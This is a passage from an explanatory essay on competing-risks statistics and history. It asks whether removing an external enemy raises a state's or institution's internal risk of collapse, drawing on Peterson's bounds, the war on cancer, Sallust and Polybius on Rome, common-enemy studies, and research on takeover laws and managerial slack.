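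The range narrows further if we assume that states without enemies would face the same internal hazard every year. That hazard can't be below 0.25%, because states collapsed at that rate at the start, before conquest had removed any of them. It can't be above 0.5% either, because fewer states would then survive without enemies than survived with them. The mean life without enemies must therefore be between about 200 and 400 years. The records fit every value in that range, so even with this strong assumption, *s* could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assumption is also doubtful, given the evidence that the risk to premodern states rose over their first two centuries.

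Peterson's limits also assume that each state would collapse internally on the same date whether or not it had enemies. But if idle soldiers turn on the government once the enemy has gone, a state that would have lasted 250 years under threat might collapse after 150, and the share surviving to year 200 could fall below 0.368. If instead war taxes were causing revolts, a state that collapsed in year 150 might have survived in peace, and the share could rise above 0.684.

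If each cause would end a state on a fixed date, removing one cause can never shorten the state's life. Under this assumption, the average *s* over the first 200 years in the example must lie between about −0.24 and 1. The assumption rules out any *s* above 1, and with it the claim that some states need their enemies, so Peterson's limits cannot test that claim.

### Why internal endings become more common

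If more states collapse from within after a threat disappears, the increase could have four causes, only one of which requires anyone to behave differently.

One reason is greater exposure, as in the imaginary drug trial. More states survive long enough to collapse, so the number of collapses rises even if the hazard does not.

Comparing hazards instead of counts accounts for exposure but not for frailty, meaning differences between states in how vulnerable they are. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with an internal hazard of 0.9% a year and an external hazard of 1.0%, and the other half are sturdy, with hazards of 0.1% and 0.2%. These hazards never change. At the start, the average internal hazard is 0.5%, with or without enemies. After a century, the average among surviving states is about 0.23% with enemies and 0.35% without them, because enemies have eliminated more of the fragile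 states.

| At year 100 | With enemies | Without enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile states still standing | 15% | 41% |
| Sturdy states still standing | 74% | 90% |
| Fragile states as a share of survivors | 17% | 31% |
| Average internal hazard of survivors | 0.23% | 0.35% |

Without enemies to remove fragile states, more of them survive to year 100. The average internal hazard of the survivors is therefore 50% higher, although each state's own internal hazard is unchanged. Since the average external hazard at that age was 0.33%, a historian comparing the two worlds would find an *s* of about a third, even though *s* is 0 for each state.

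Frailty also leads to a wrong estimate when a historian has only the records with enemies. A historian who assumes the risks are independent would estimate from those records that 70% of the states would last a century without enemies, but the true figure is 66%. Peterson's limits, here 45% to 76%, contain the true figure because the dates are still fixed. Rowley (2017) explains that in medical data, hidden differences that affect several risks together can make the causes of death dependent, and that survival data alone cannot show whether this has happened.

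People who say that a state needs an enemy usually mean that the enemy affects how people in the state behave. Once the threat has gone, factions may stop cooperating, or the government may cut its army and lower taxes. Such responses change an individual state's hazard, either up or down.

The last reason is relabelling. Suppose a kingdom has a 0.2% chance each year of falling to its neighbour. It annexes the neighbour, whose nobles keep their estates and ambitions and now have a 0.2% chance each year of bringing the kingdom down by revolt. The external hazard has fallen by 0.2 points and the internal hazard has risen by the same amount, so *s* is 1. This is correct as a forecast, since the kingdom is no safer, but misleading as an explanation, because the same people pose the same danger and no new threat has developed inside the kingdom. Relabelling cannot change the total hazard, so comparing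 totals before and after the annexation avoids the problem.

Changes in the official classification of diseases can affect which cause a death is assigned to. The classification used in the United States changed twice between 1970 and 2000, but a supplement to Honoré and Lleras-Muney's study of cancer deaths cites earlier research that found little effect on broad causes such as cancer and heart disease. Studies that compared death certificates with autopsies found that the certificates' accuracy had barely changed since the 1960s, except perhaps for the very old. Historians have no comparable way to check why a state fell, and whether they count a province's revolt as internal or external can depend on how recently the state annexed it.

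### American cancer deaths as heart disease declined

*Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2006) is the best-known attempt to deal with dependent causes in real records. President Nixon declared a war on cancer in 1971, but the age-adjusted cancer death rate in 2000 was essentially the same as in the early 1970s, while the death rate from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. The paper examines whether the success against heart disease was obscuring progress against cancer. According to a 2004 draft, fewer heart deaths leave "more and perhaps different individuals at risk for cancer", a phrase that covers both greater exposure and possible differences in frailty. Among people under 20, who rarely die of heart disease, cancer deaths had fallen by more than half since 1973.

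"Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer" first applies Peterson's limits to deaths of Americans over 45. These limits are too wide to show whether survival from cancer improved between 1970 and 2000. The paper therefore adds the assumption that, over those thirty years, one factor multiplied everyone's latent time until death from cancer and another multiplied their latent time until death from cardiovascular disease. It assumes nothing about how the two times are related, but treats all other causes of death as independent of both. It then uses a computer to test many pairs of factors and keeps those for which some hypothetical population could have produced the actual deaths in both years.

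In the draft, the time until death from cancer grew by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women. The same method gave only 6% and 9% under the assumption that causes of death are independent. For lung cancer, which shares smoking as a cause with heart disease, the assumption changed the direction of the trend. Under independence, the time until death had shortened in every group since 1970, but without it the time had lengthened by about 17% for white men.

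These results assume a common stretching factor. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept this assumption for cancer but dropped it for cardiovascular disease, the limits typically ran from 0.5 to 2.3, so time until death from cancer might have halved or more than doubled. Only one of twelve estimates ruled out no change. The results for Black Americans were not robust, perhaps partly because of errors in recorded ages. Kim (2023), in *Partially identifying competing risks models*, later applied a different method of calculating limits to an extended version of the data and found different patterns.

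The supplement to the published article also estimates what would happen if one of the diseases disappeared, which is the closest parallel to the end of conquest. At the death rates of 2000, 75.6% of white men who reached 45 would survive past 75. The figure would be between 78.5% and 84.8% if cancer disappeared, and between 75.6% and 91.9% if cardiovascular disease disappeared. Even with the extra assumption, the data are consistent with no more men surviving past 75 if the leading cause of death were eliminated. A historian who wants to know what the end of conquest would do for states that mostly ended by conquest faces the same problem, with far fewer cases and less reliable records.

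### Using differences between states

Historical records usually contain more than dates and causes. They may also describe a state's terrain, its population or the strength of its neighbours, which statisticians call covariates. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, set out conditions under which the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer applies when covariates are available.

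Their model gives each cause its own baseline hazard, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the covariates *x*. The chance that conquest would come after time *t*₁ and internal collapse after time *t*₂ is then

*K*(exp(−*Z*₁(*t*₁)*φ*₁(*x*)), exp(−*Z*₂(*t*₂)*φ*₂(*x*)))

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the accumulated baseline hazards, *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are the factors for conquest and collapse, and *K* is a function that describes how the two causes are related. If the causes are independent, *K* multiplies its two arguments. The model places almost no restrictions on the shape of *K*, so it does not require the causes to be independent.

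Heckman and Taber's *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis* outlines the proof, which recovers the unknown parts one at a time. Early in the life of a group of states, neither cause has removed many of them, so selection has not yet distorted the comparison. The ratio of early conquest rates between states with different covariates therefore gives *φ*₁, and the ratio of early collapse rates gives *φ*₂. Comparing total survival at a fixed date across states with every possible combination of the two factors then traces out *K*. Finally, the survival of states whose covariates push the risk of conquest towards zero depends on internal causes alone, and so shows the historian how states survive without an external enemy.

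That last step is intuitive. Some states, perhaps on remote islands, have always been nearly free of enemies, and their records show how long such states last. But the theorem requires the two factors to take every positive value in every combination, and real covariates have a limited range. No state has had a risk of conquest of exactly zero, so extrapolating to zero relies on the formula. Honoré and Lleras-Muney, who worked with categories such as race and sex, repeated Crowder's judgement that the conditions are often unrealistic. Heckman and Taber add that a model can be identified in theory and still be impossible to estimate consistently.

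The formula itself also has a problem when applied to states. Remoteness may change how a government behaves as well as how often anyone attacks it. *K* describes one fixed relationship for all states, so the model cannot represent an island whose factions quarrel because no enemy has ever united them, unless the effect happens to enter through *φ*₂. *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a set of notes on the theorem, observes that independence may fail even among people with the same covariates if one person's behaviour affects all the risks. The same applies to a government that raises taxes to pay for its defence.

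Another approach is to look for a covariate that affects only one of the causes. The height of a mountain range on the frontier, for example, might affect conquest without affecting revolts. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) studies a model with two such covariates, one for each cause, and a particular family of relationships between the causes. It finds that a single informative two-by-two table of outcomes at one date is enough to identify how strongly the causes depend on each other. The paper also distinguishes whether an assumption gives a unique answer from whether records could contradict it. An assumption may give a unique answer for any possible records, so that none could contradict it, or it may conflict with some possible records and still leave several answers for the rest.

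*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that any restriction informative enough to help is untestable. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because records might contradict the assumption about mountains but could never confirm it. Nobody can observe when a conquered state would otherwise have collapsed, so support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of how mountains affect politics.

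### What it means to remove a cause

Some statisticians think that using latent dates was a mistake. In 1978 Ross Prentice and his colleagues objected that the approach rested on unwarranted assumptions and that the dates had no physical interpretation. It is hard to say, for example, what it would mean for Poland to collapse from within some years after its neighbours had divided up the last of its territory in 1795. Prentice and his colleagues preferred cause-specific hazards, which researchers can estimate from records without assumptions about latent dates. They also argued that there is no definite answer to how long units would last without a given cause of failure until someone specifies how that cause is to be removed.

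*Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) shows that simulating competing risks doesn't require latent dates. Drawing the date each state ends from the total hazard of 0.5% a year, then tossing a coin to decide between conquest and collapse, reproduces the records in the example without giving any conquered state a date on which it would have collapsed. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) warns about a common shortcut. To estimate the hazard of collapse, analysts routinely treat a conquered state as one that left the study. This gives the correct hazard in the world that produced the records, but it doesn't show what would happen in a world without conquest.

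If we accept this objection, *s* still has a meaning, but it becomes a comparison of two internal hazards rather than a property of hidden dates. One is the hazard while the enemy exists, and the other is the hazard after a particular event has removed the enemy. Records from a world with enemies give evidence only about the first.

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) sets out when researchers can calculate what would happen if a competing cause were eliminated. The main condition is called exchangeability. For states, it means that among those with the same recorded history, the ones rivals conquered were no closer to collapse than the ones rivals left alone. A historian would need good data on everything that makes both invasion and revolt more likely, such as the state of the treasury and the loyalty of the army. The condition is unlikely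 to hold exactly, because invaders time their attacks partly around weaknesses that were never recorded.

The most direct evidence comes from outside events that remove a threat for reasons unconnected with the state's own condition, much as the change in gas supply removed a means of suicide. For example, a hostile neighbour might collapse in a succession dispute or lose a war to a distant power. Historians can then compare the change in the state's internal hazard with the change in similar states that kept their enemies. A state that defeats its own enemy is a much worse test, because the strength that won the war may also protect it from revolt.

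Timing helps to separate frailty from behaviour. If all enemies vanish in year 100 in the example with fragile and sturdy states, the average internal hazard stays at 0.23% at that moment because the same states are still standing. By year 150 it has fallen to 0.20%, compared with 0.17% if the enemies had remained. Through frailty alone, losing enemies therefore slows the decline in the average hazard but doesn't cause a rise, at least when each state's own hazard is constant. If internal collapses become more frequent among the same states within a few years of losing an enemy, the likelier explanations are a change in behaviour, relabelling, or another shock at the same time.

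That last possibility makes a comparison with states that kept their enemies important, but the comparison is often missing. The decline of conquest after 1945 removed a threat from most of the world at roughly the same time, leaving few states that still faced the old level of danger. Smaller events, in which one state loses an enemy and others do not, allow a clearer comparison. But such events are few, and their results apply most directly to threats that disappear in the same way.

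## Do factions grow when a shared enemy disappears?

Historians have argued since antiquity that factions grow when a shared enemy disappears. The classic case is Rome, where political killings began thirteen years after the city destroyed Carthage, its greatest rival. Hardly anyone has tested the claim directly. Most studies test whether a new threat brings people together, which is a different question.

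### Sallust on the fear of Carthage

Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, after three wars over more than a century. About a hundred years later, the historian Sallust, who had sided with Julius Caesar in a civil war, traced Rome's party conflict back to that victory. In *The War with Jugurtha*, he claims that the senate and the people had governed together with moderation until then because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state".

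Sallust argues that once the fear had gone, peace and plenty made Romans arrogant. Nobles abused their rank, ordinary citizens abused their freedom, and everyone grabbed what they could. In his account, the nobles came out ahead because they were better organised, and a few men gained control of the treasury, the provinces and the high offices. Ordinary Romans were left with military service and poverty, while generals shared the spoils with their friends and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' families off their land. Open conflict came when the brothers Tiberius and Gaius Gracchus, themselves nobles, took the people's side. The nobility killed Tiberius in 133 BC and Gaius in 121 BC.

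In the earlier *Catilinae Coniuratio*, Sallust writes that the love of money grew first, then the love of power, and that both spread slowly before they took over the whole state. On this account, the internal hazard would climb over decades rather than jump in the year after an enemy vanished, which makes it much harder to trace back to the loss of that enemy.

Sallust also treats two causes as one. Victory both removed the fear and brought in the wealth, so we cannot tell from Rome's history which of them increased faction. If it was the wealth, a state whose enemy collapsed for unrelated reasons, leaving no plunder, might see no increase in faction.

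### Rome's record

Romans had fought each other over power long before 146 BC, often while enemies were close. By their own tradition, the common soldiers first withdrew from the city in 494 BC, during wars with neighbouring peoples, and refused to serve until they were granted tribunes, officials who would protect them. The struggle between the hereditary elite, called patricians, and everyone else, called plebeians, lasted until 287 BC. During those two centuries Rome fought the Etruscan city of Veii, the Samnites, and a Gallic army that sacked Rome itself. The early dates are unreliable, but historians accept that the strife and the wars overlapped.

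In the *Histories*, Sallust wrote that the early Republic was harmonious while it feared the Etruscans, and that the patricians began to oppress the plebeians once that fear had passed. But in the same passage he says the plebeians were bearing both taxes and military service in constant wars when they seceded. Rome still had enemies, and fighting them was one of the plebeians' grievances.

*Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean* (Paleo‐Paz, 2023) shows that Sallust dated the start of Rome's decline earlier in each successive work. In the book on Catiline, decline begins when the general Sulla returns from the East, more than sixty years after Carthage fell. In the book on Jugurtha, it begins with the fall of Carthage. In the *Histories*, Romans are prone to discord from the outset, and fear of whichever enemy they face at the time holds it in check. This last version is nearly impossible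 to refute, because Rome defeated enemies so often that almost any outbreak of strife came soon after a victory.

Carthage was also a poor candidate for the enemy that held Rome together in 146 BC. Under the peace of 201 BC it had given up all but ten of its warships and could not go to war without Rome's permission. Destroying it therefore removed an external hazard close to zero, and *s*, which divides by that hazard, is not useful here. Sallust's argument is about fear, and a state's fear can differ greatly from the danger it faces. If fear is what matters, a state might stay united without a real enemy, or lose its unity while it still has one.

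Rome also had dangerous enemies after 146 BC. In 105 BC migrating northern tribes, the Cimbri and Teutones, destroyed a Roman army at Arausio in southern Gaul, killing 80,000 soldiers according to ancient writers. Sallust ends *The War with Jugurtha* with Italy in terror. Voters responded by electing the general Marius consul five years in a row. The worst political violence of that period came in 100 BC, the year after he beat the last of the invaders, which fits Sallust's argument well.

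Rome's factions also fought each other while they had a foreign enemy. In 88 BC Mithridates, the king of Pontus on the Black Sea, overran Rome's province in Asia Minor and had tens of thousands of Romans and Italians killed. That same year Sulla marched his own army on Rome because his opponents had taken the command against Mithridates from him and given it to Marius. Romans knew Mithridates was a real enemy, but he threatened a rich province overseas rather than the city, and the war against him was a prize worth fighting over.

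The violence has many other possible explanations. Long campaigns overseas kept small farmers away from their land while the rich bought it up. Generals began to recruit men without property, who looked to their commander for a reward when they left the army. Rome's Italian allies went to war with it in 91 BC after it refused them citizenship. Most of these pressures came from conquest, so a defender of Sallust could also attribute them to the absence of a serious rival. But this mechanism is different from the loss of fear, and it would not affect a state that became secure without building an empire.

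A single case also cannot show that the hazard rose. The Republic had lasted 363 years from its traditional founding when Carthage fell in 146 BC, and it lasted another 119 until Augustus became sole ruler in 27 BC. If its internal hazard had been a constant 0.2% a year, it would still have had about a 21% chance of ending within 119 years of Carthage's fall. Sallust also chose his starting date after he had seen how things turned out.

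### Polybius's forecast

The Greek historian Polybius has the advantage of having written before the civil wars. Lane (2026) recounts in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* that he came to Rome as a hostage, became a friend of Scipio Aemilianus, and was beside him when his army burned Carthage. Polybius wanted to explain how Rome had conquered most of the Mediterranean within 53 years without falling into civil strife, and credited its constitution, which divided power among the consuls, the senate and the people.

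Polybius, in *The Histories*, agrees that a common danger makes the consuls, senate and people cooperate, and that safety and wealth then make people idle and overbearing. But he thinks the constitution corrects the problem, because if one part tried to dominate, the other two could block it. Consuls needed the senate to supply their armies, the senate needed the people to confirm its most serious judgments, and the people relied on senators for public contracts and as judges. On this view, the end of a threat increases the strain on the state, but *s* stays close to 0 as long as the checks hold.

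In a passage that Novo Scriptorium's *Polybius on the decay of states* (2020) reproduces in translation, Polybius predicts that a state with "supremacy and uncontested sovereignty" will grow extravagant and its citizens will compete too fiercely for office. Ambitious politicians will then flatter the masses until mob rule replaces the constitution. He may have known about the killing of Tiberius Gracchus, but he died around 118 BC, before Sulla's march on Rome. He was right about the rivalry for office, but the Republic ended in the rule of one man, not mob rule. His forecast also had no date, so almost any eventual end of the Republic would have seemed to confirm it.

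### Why an enemy might hold a group together

The sociologist Georg Simmel turned the idea into a general theory at the start of the twentieth century. He argued that conflict with outsiders forces a group to unite, and that complete victory can be dangerous because it removes the tension that held the group together but not the forces pulling it apart. He thought a shrewd leader might therefore make sure some enemies remain. But he also saw that war could destroy a badly divided state.

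Lewis Coser developed that qualification in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). A group that has little in common to begin with, or whose members think the threat concerns only some of them, may respond to an enemy with apathy and fall apart. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed the evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science and concluded that the hypothesis was "not uniformly true". He expected outside conflict to unite a group only under certain conditions:

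- The conflict poses a threat that falls on all members alike, and there is something the group can usefully do about it.
- The group already existed and had some cohesion before the conflict began.
- Its leaders have enough authority to enforce unity and can offer members support.

Mithridates fails the first condition, since he threatened Romans in Asia far more than Romans in Rome.

*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* compares a natural threat with a deliberate attacker. Against a natural threat, every bit of effort helps, so shared protection depends on the sum of all contributions. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so protection depends on the smallest contribution.

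Suppose two factions each decide whether to help protect the country, and helping lowers a faction's own welfare by 3. In a famine, each faction that fills the granaries raises the welfare of both by 2. In an invasion, both factions gain 4 if both defend the walls, and neither gains anything if either stays home.

| What a faction does | Its payoff, famine | Its payoff, invader |
|---|---|---|
| Helps, and so does the other | 1 | 1 |
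| Helps alone | −1 | −3 |
| Leaves the work to the other | 2 | 0 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |

When famine threatens, each faction does better by shirking, whatever the other does, so neither fills the granaries and both end up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When an invader threatens, a faction that expects the other to help gets 1 by helping and 0 by shirking, so it helps. Both factions get 1 from cooperating in either case, but under invasion neither can gain by shirking while the other helps.

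But the invader doesn't guarantee unity. If each faction expects the other to stay at home, neither will man the walls, because a faction that helps alone loses 3 and achieves nothing. This is a stag hunt, a game with one good outcome and one bad one, where the result depends on what the players expect of each other. An enemy can fail to unite factions that don't already trust each other, which explains why Coser and Stein insisted on some cohesion beforehand.

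Later models add conditions. De Jaegher (2022), in *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action*, finds that an adversary who always strikes at the smallest contribution can keep everyone working hard. If the contributions are interdependent enough, the group is better off with the adversary than without one. This resembles an *s* above 1, though it concerns the group's welfare and not its survival. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, show that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders commit first, so that he can see who has left a gap, and if he cannot commit to attacking at random. Whether joint defence then becomes more likely depends on the costs and benefits.

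None of these models covers what happens when the enemy goes away. In the example, the need for walls disappears along with the invader, so a faction that stops manning them harms nobody. The danger must come from something else the factions could fight over, such as control of the government. Suppose each faction gets 5 from sharing power, and a faction that seizes power can expect 7 after losses in the struggle. Without an enemy, each faction gains by trying to seize power. If an invader would conquer the country with probability *q* during the struggle and leave both factions with nothing, seizing power is worth only 7(1 − *q*). This is less than 5 when *q* is above two-sevenths, or about 29%, so an invader with a 10% chance of conquest would not deter either faction.

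By this reasoning, only an enemy strong enough to exploit a civil war keeps the peace at home. The state loses nothing when a weak enemy disappears, so *s* would be 0 for minor threats and might be well above 0 for mortal ones. Carthage in 146 BC was a minor threat, so its destruction should have changed little unless Romans greatly overestimated the danger.

### Tests of whether threats unite people

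Psychologists have the most favourable evidence, mostly from small groups. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp in Oklahoma for 22 boys, divided them into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon raiding each other's cabins. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply. The share of friends whom boys chose from the other group rose from about 6% to 36% in one group and from about 8% to 23% in the other. A shared task brought the boys together without a common enemy, which suggests that an institution without rivals could find other ways to hold its factions together. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes many later studies in which hostile groups began to like each other when they faced a common enemy.

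In *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Social Dilemmas* (1994), Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef tested how competition between groups affects cooperation in the laboratory. Players in teams of three chose between keeping money and contributing it to their team. Some teams competed against another team of three and others played alone, but contributing cost each player the same in both games. Players contributed much more often when they had a rival, although keeping the money was the selfish choice in both games. The rival teams' contributions cancelled out, so all six players would have earned more if nobody had contributed. The experiment lasted one session, and no team lost a rival during it.

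Evidence from whole countries is weaker. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel found no relation between countries' conflicts abroad and their conflicts at home. *External and Internal Conflict Behavior Among Nations, 1966-1967* repeated the test on 125 countries and at first found a moderately strong positive correlation. It disappeared after adjustment for population, because large countries have more of both kinds of conflict. This result doesn't support the idea that outside conflict brings internal peace, but two years of data can't show what happened inside any one country as its enemies came and went.

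The most thorough recent test concerns the United States, where many writers blame party polarization on the collapse of the Soviet Union. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) reports three studies. For the first, Myrick identified 71 security crises that 30 countries caused for the United States between 1873 and 2015, and collected the speeches in Congress that mentioned those countries. She then trained a program to predict each speaker's party from the words alone. If its predictions are right only half the time, they are no better than chance, which means that the parties talk about the country in the same way.

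The program's accuracy was about 73%. In sessions when a country had caused a crisis, its accuracy for speeches about that country fell by 1.2 percentage points. When Myrick also controlled for other things happening in each session, the fall shrank to 0.8 points and was barely distinguishable from zero. Crises before 1940 account for most of the effect, and in recent decades crises have tended to coincide with slightly more partisan speech.

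Her second study used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between how the president's own party and the opposition rated him. The gap, which could be at most 2, narrowed by about 0.08 during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Crises that turned violent had a somewhat larger and longer effect. An election year widened the gap by about 0.12.

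The third study, in June 2019, was an experiment with 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing, and the others read a report on the threat from China, which Myrick attributed either to non-partisan experts or to the Trump administration. When the report came from experts, the difference between the parties in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as in the group that read nothing. When it came from the administration, the difference was twice as large. Neither version had much effect on how partisans felt about each other. People who read nothing rated their own party 53 points above the other on a 100-point scale, and reading a report reduced that gap by one to three points, which could easily be chance.

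Myrick concludes that reactions to a threat mostly reflect how divided the country already was. The stag hunt gives the same result, since factions that expect the worst of each other won't cooperate just because an enemy has appeared. But her three studies cover one large, secure country, and she thinks small states with hostile neighbours may respond differently.

In *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?*, Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee (2025) also ran an experiment on Americans, varying how threatened they felt from abroad and then measuring their attachment to the nation and to their party. According to Poli Sci Data's summary of the article, *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, the threat strengthened national identification, mainly in the form of greater hostility towards foreigners. Partisans remained just as attached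 to their party unless they saw the two loyalties as conflicting. A government could therefore increase patriotism without weakening its factions.

War might unite people in a way that reports about China cannot. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues, 2016) brings together nearly twenty studies, with data from more than forty countries. Most of the studies compare people who suffered violence in a war with otherwise similar people from the same country who suffered less. Those who suffered more tended to join more community groups and to behave more generously in experiments. The pattern held in places as different as Sierra Leone, Uganda and Nepal.

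Applying this result to factions requires care because many of the wars were civil wars, in which the enemy was a fellow citizen. Bauer and colleagues found some evidence that people became more cooperative mainly towards their own group. If that group is a village or an ethnic community, its greater solidarity may make the country harder to hold together. People who survived and stayed may also differ from those who fled or died, although several of the studies examined this and still found the effect.

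### Gaining a threat and losing one

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who have just gained a threat, so it supports Sallust's claim about a state that has lost one only if the effect works equally well in reverse. It may not. If crises unite people for only a few weeks, a rivalry that has lasted forty years may no longer be uniting anyone, and its end would not reduce unity. Unity may also outlast the danger that created it. Bauer and colleagues mostly described people after the fighting had stopped, often years after, and those people were still cooperating more.

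The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the obvious modern case of a lost threat, and American politics became more polarized afterwards. But the parties' language about foreign crises had already begun to diverge in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. Around the end of the Cold War, Southern states were also moving to the Republicans, income inequality was growing, Congress was adopting rules that rewarded party discipline, and news media were splitting along party lines. Myrick adds that scholars used the Soviet case both to build the theory and to test it, so the theory could hardly have failed the test.

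The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a partial test of this idea. They united the parties at once, but within two years partisan language about foreign adversaries and the gap between the parties in presidential approval had both reached the highest levels recorded up to then. Al-Qaeda was still a threat, so the loss of a shared enemy does not explain why the unity ended.

Yugoslavia fits Sallust's claim better. Its republics had feared a Soviet invasion since the break with Stalin in 1948, and the federation broke up within two years of the fall of the communist governments around it. Myrick cites work by Dusko Sekulic that attributes the break-up to the loss of the Soviet threat. However, Tito, Yugoslavia's leader since the war, had died in 1980, and the country had spent the following decade in a debt crisis. The collapse of communism removed the enemy but also discredited the ruling party.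 As in Rome, the end of the threat came with other changes large enough to break a state on their own.

In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book, Myrick (2026) says that foreign and security policy is more central to party conflict in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel than in the United States. All three democracies face a serious military threat, and the issue that divides their parties is how to deal with the enemy. These cases fit poorly with the idea that losing an enemy divides a state, which implies that states with an enemy should be comparatively united on foreign policy. However, this compares only a few countries, and they might be even more divided without the threat.

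### From division to breakdown

Even if losing an enemy did increase polarization, *s* might not be above 0, because Myrick's studies measure words, approval ratings and feelings, not breakdowns. In the running example, an *s* of 0.5 requires the internal hazard to rise by half. Nobody knows how many points on a scale of party dislike would produce that rise, or whether any number would. The United States became far more polarized after 1991, but its constitution survived.

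Factions can also be useful. By withdrawing from the city, the plebeians won tribunes and eventually access to the consulship, and Machiavelli argued in the sixteenth century that this quarrelling had kept the Republic free. The checks Polybius described in Rome's government also depend on rivalry among its parts. A state in which nobody opposes the leadership may be more vulnerable to a takeover by insiders than one with openly competing parties.

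Myrick's 2025 book, *Polarization and International Politics*, considers the reverse effect, in which division at home causes weakness abroad. In a survey before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises, telling half that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was. People tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and reject the same response by the other party's. Voters who judge this way cannot hold a president to account for foreign policy, and allies cannot rely on agreements that the next president may drop. One example she gives is the nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama concluded without Republican support and Trump withdrew from. During the American war with Iran in 2026, a large majority of Republicans supported Trump's actions and a large majority of Democrats opposed them.

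If she is right, factions can also raise the external hazard, so the two hazards are not independent even when no enemy has come or gone. An authority with no rivals would avoid this effect, because nobody outside could exploit its divisions. Its factions would endanger it only from within, and judging by Rome, that danger can take a long time to appear. Sulla marched on the city 58 years after Carthage fell, and only 35 years have passed since the Soviet Union broke up.

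## Do institutions without rivals become complacent or stop improving?

Institutions without rivals probably do become slacker, but the best evidence comes from firms and more often concerns profits than survival. Institutions may become complacent, meaning that their vigilance and effort fall when danger is out of sight, or they may stagnate, meaning that they adapt more slowly because nothing selects against poor practice. An institution can stagnate without becoming complacent, like a fire brigade that carefully tests its hand pumps long after other towns have bought engines.

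Either complacency or stagnation could push *s* above 0 once an enemy has gone. But they work at different speeds, and stagnation can destroy an institution only in combination with an outside cause.

### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He saw that managers without competitors may take part of their gains as an easier life, without cutting costs or withdrawing failing products, because the company will survive anyway. This problem is separate from the high prices that critics of monopoly usually complain about. Adam Smith had called monopoly "a great enemy to good management" in 1776.

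Harvey Leibenstein turned the remark into a theory. Economists of his day mostly studied allocative efficiency, which concerns whether labour and materials go to the uses people value most. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Leibenstein argued that allocative losses were trivial and that other kinds of inefficiency mattered much more. He meant the gap between what a firm gets out of its workers and machines and what it could get, now called X-inefficiency. In a later note on the article, *This Week's Citation Classic*, he put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the allocative loss in some cases. He attributed it to incomplete employment contracts, people's freedom to choose how hard they work, and firms' failure to maximise profits. Competition limits the gap because customers leave a firm whose costs rise too far.

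Leibenstein's article drew heavy criticism, led by George Stigler, as Perelman (2011) recounts in *Retrospectives*. Stigler objected that what Leibenstein called waste might be something people wanted. A manager who goes home at four produces less but gains free time, and calling this inefficient assumes that only output counts. The objection matters less for durability, because if the manager's absence leaves a fault unrepaired, the institution is more likely to fail, however much he values the time off. Evidence is a harder problem, since slack firms may differ from hard-pressed ones in many other ways.

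### American takeover laws

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. This is a forced absorption, so it is part of the firm's external hazard. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed "business combination" laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Under these laws, a buyer whose shareholding crossed a set threshold could not merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Corporate raiders often repaid their loans by selling parts of the target, so the delay could make a raid impossible to finance.

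Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when the threat of takeover weakens. Each law protected companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Delaware's 1988 law, for example, protected a company incorporated in Delaware that owned a factory in New York, but not a company incorporated in California that owned the factory next door. Both factories faced the same local economy, so any gap that opened between them after 1988 probably came from the law.

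"Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) uses data on US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995 to study state laws that protected companies from hostile takeovers. In protected companies, the share of plants that closed each year fell by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 9%, and the share of new plants fell by 1.9 points, from nearly 7%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for office staff. Protected plants fell about one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking, and their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points. Productivity dropped more two years or more after the law than in the first year, which fits a gradual loss of effort.

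These companies did not grow, contrary to the common theory that unsupervised managers expand their companies. Their managers avoided the hard decisions involved in closing plants, which means confronting unions and laying people off, and in opening them, which means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues. Higher wages may also have helped them avoid conflict with workers.

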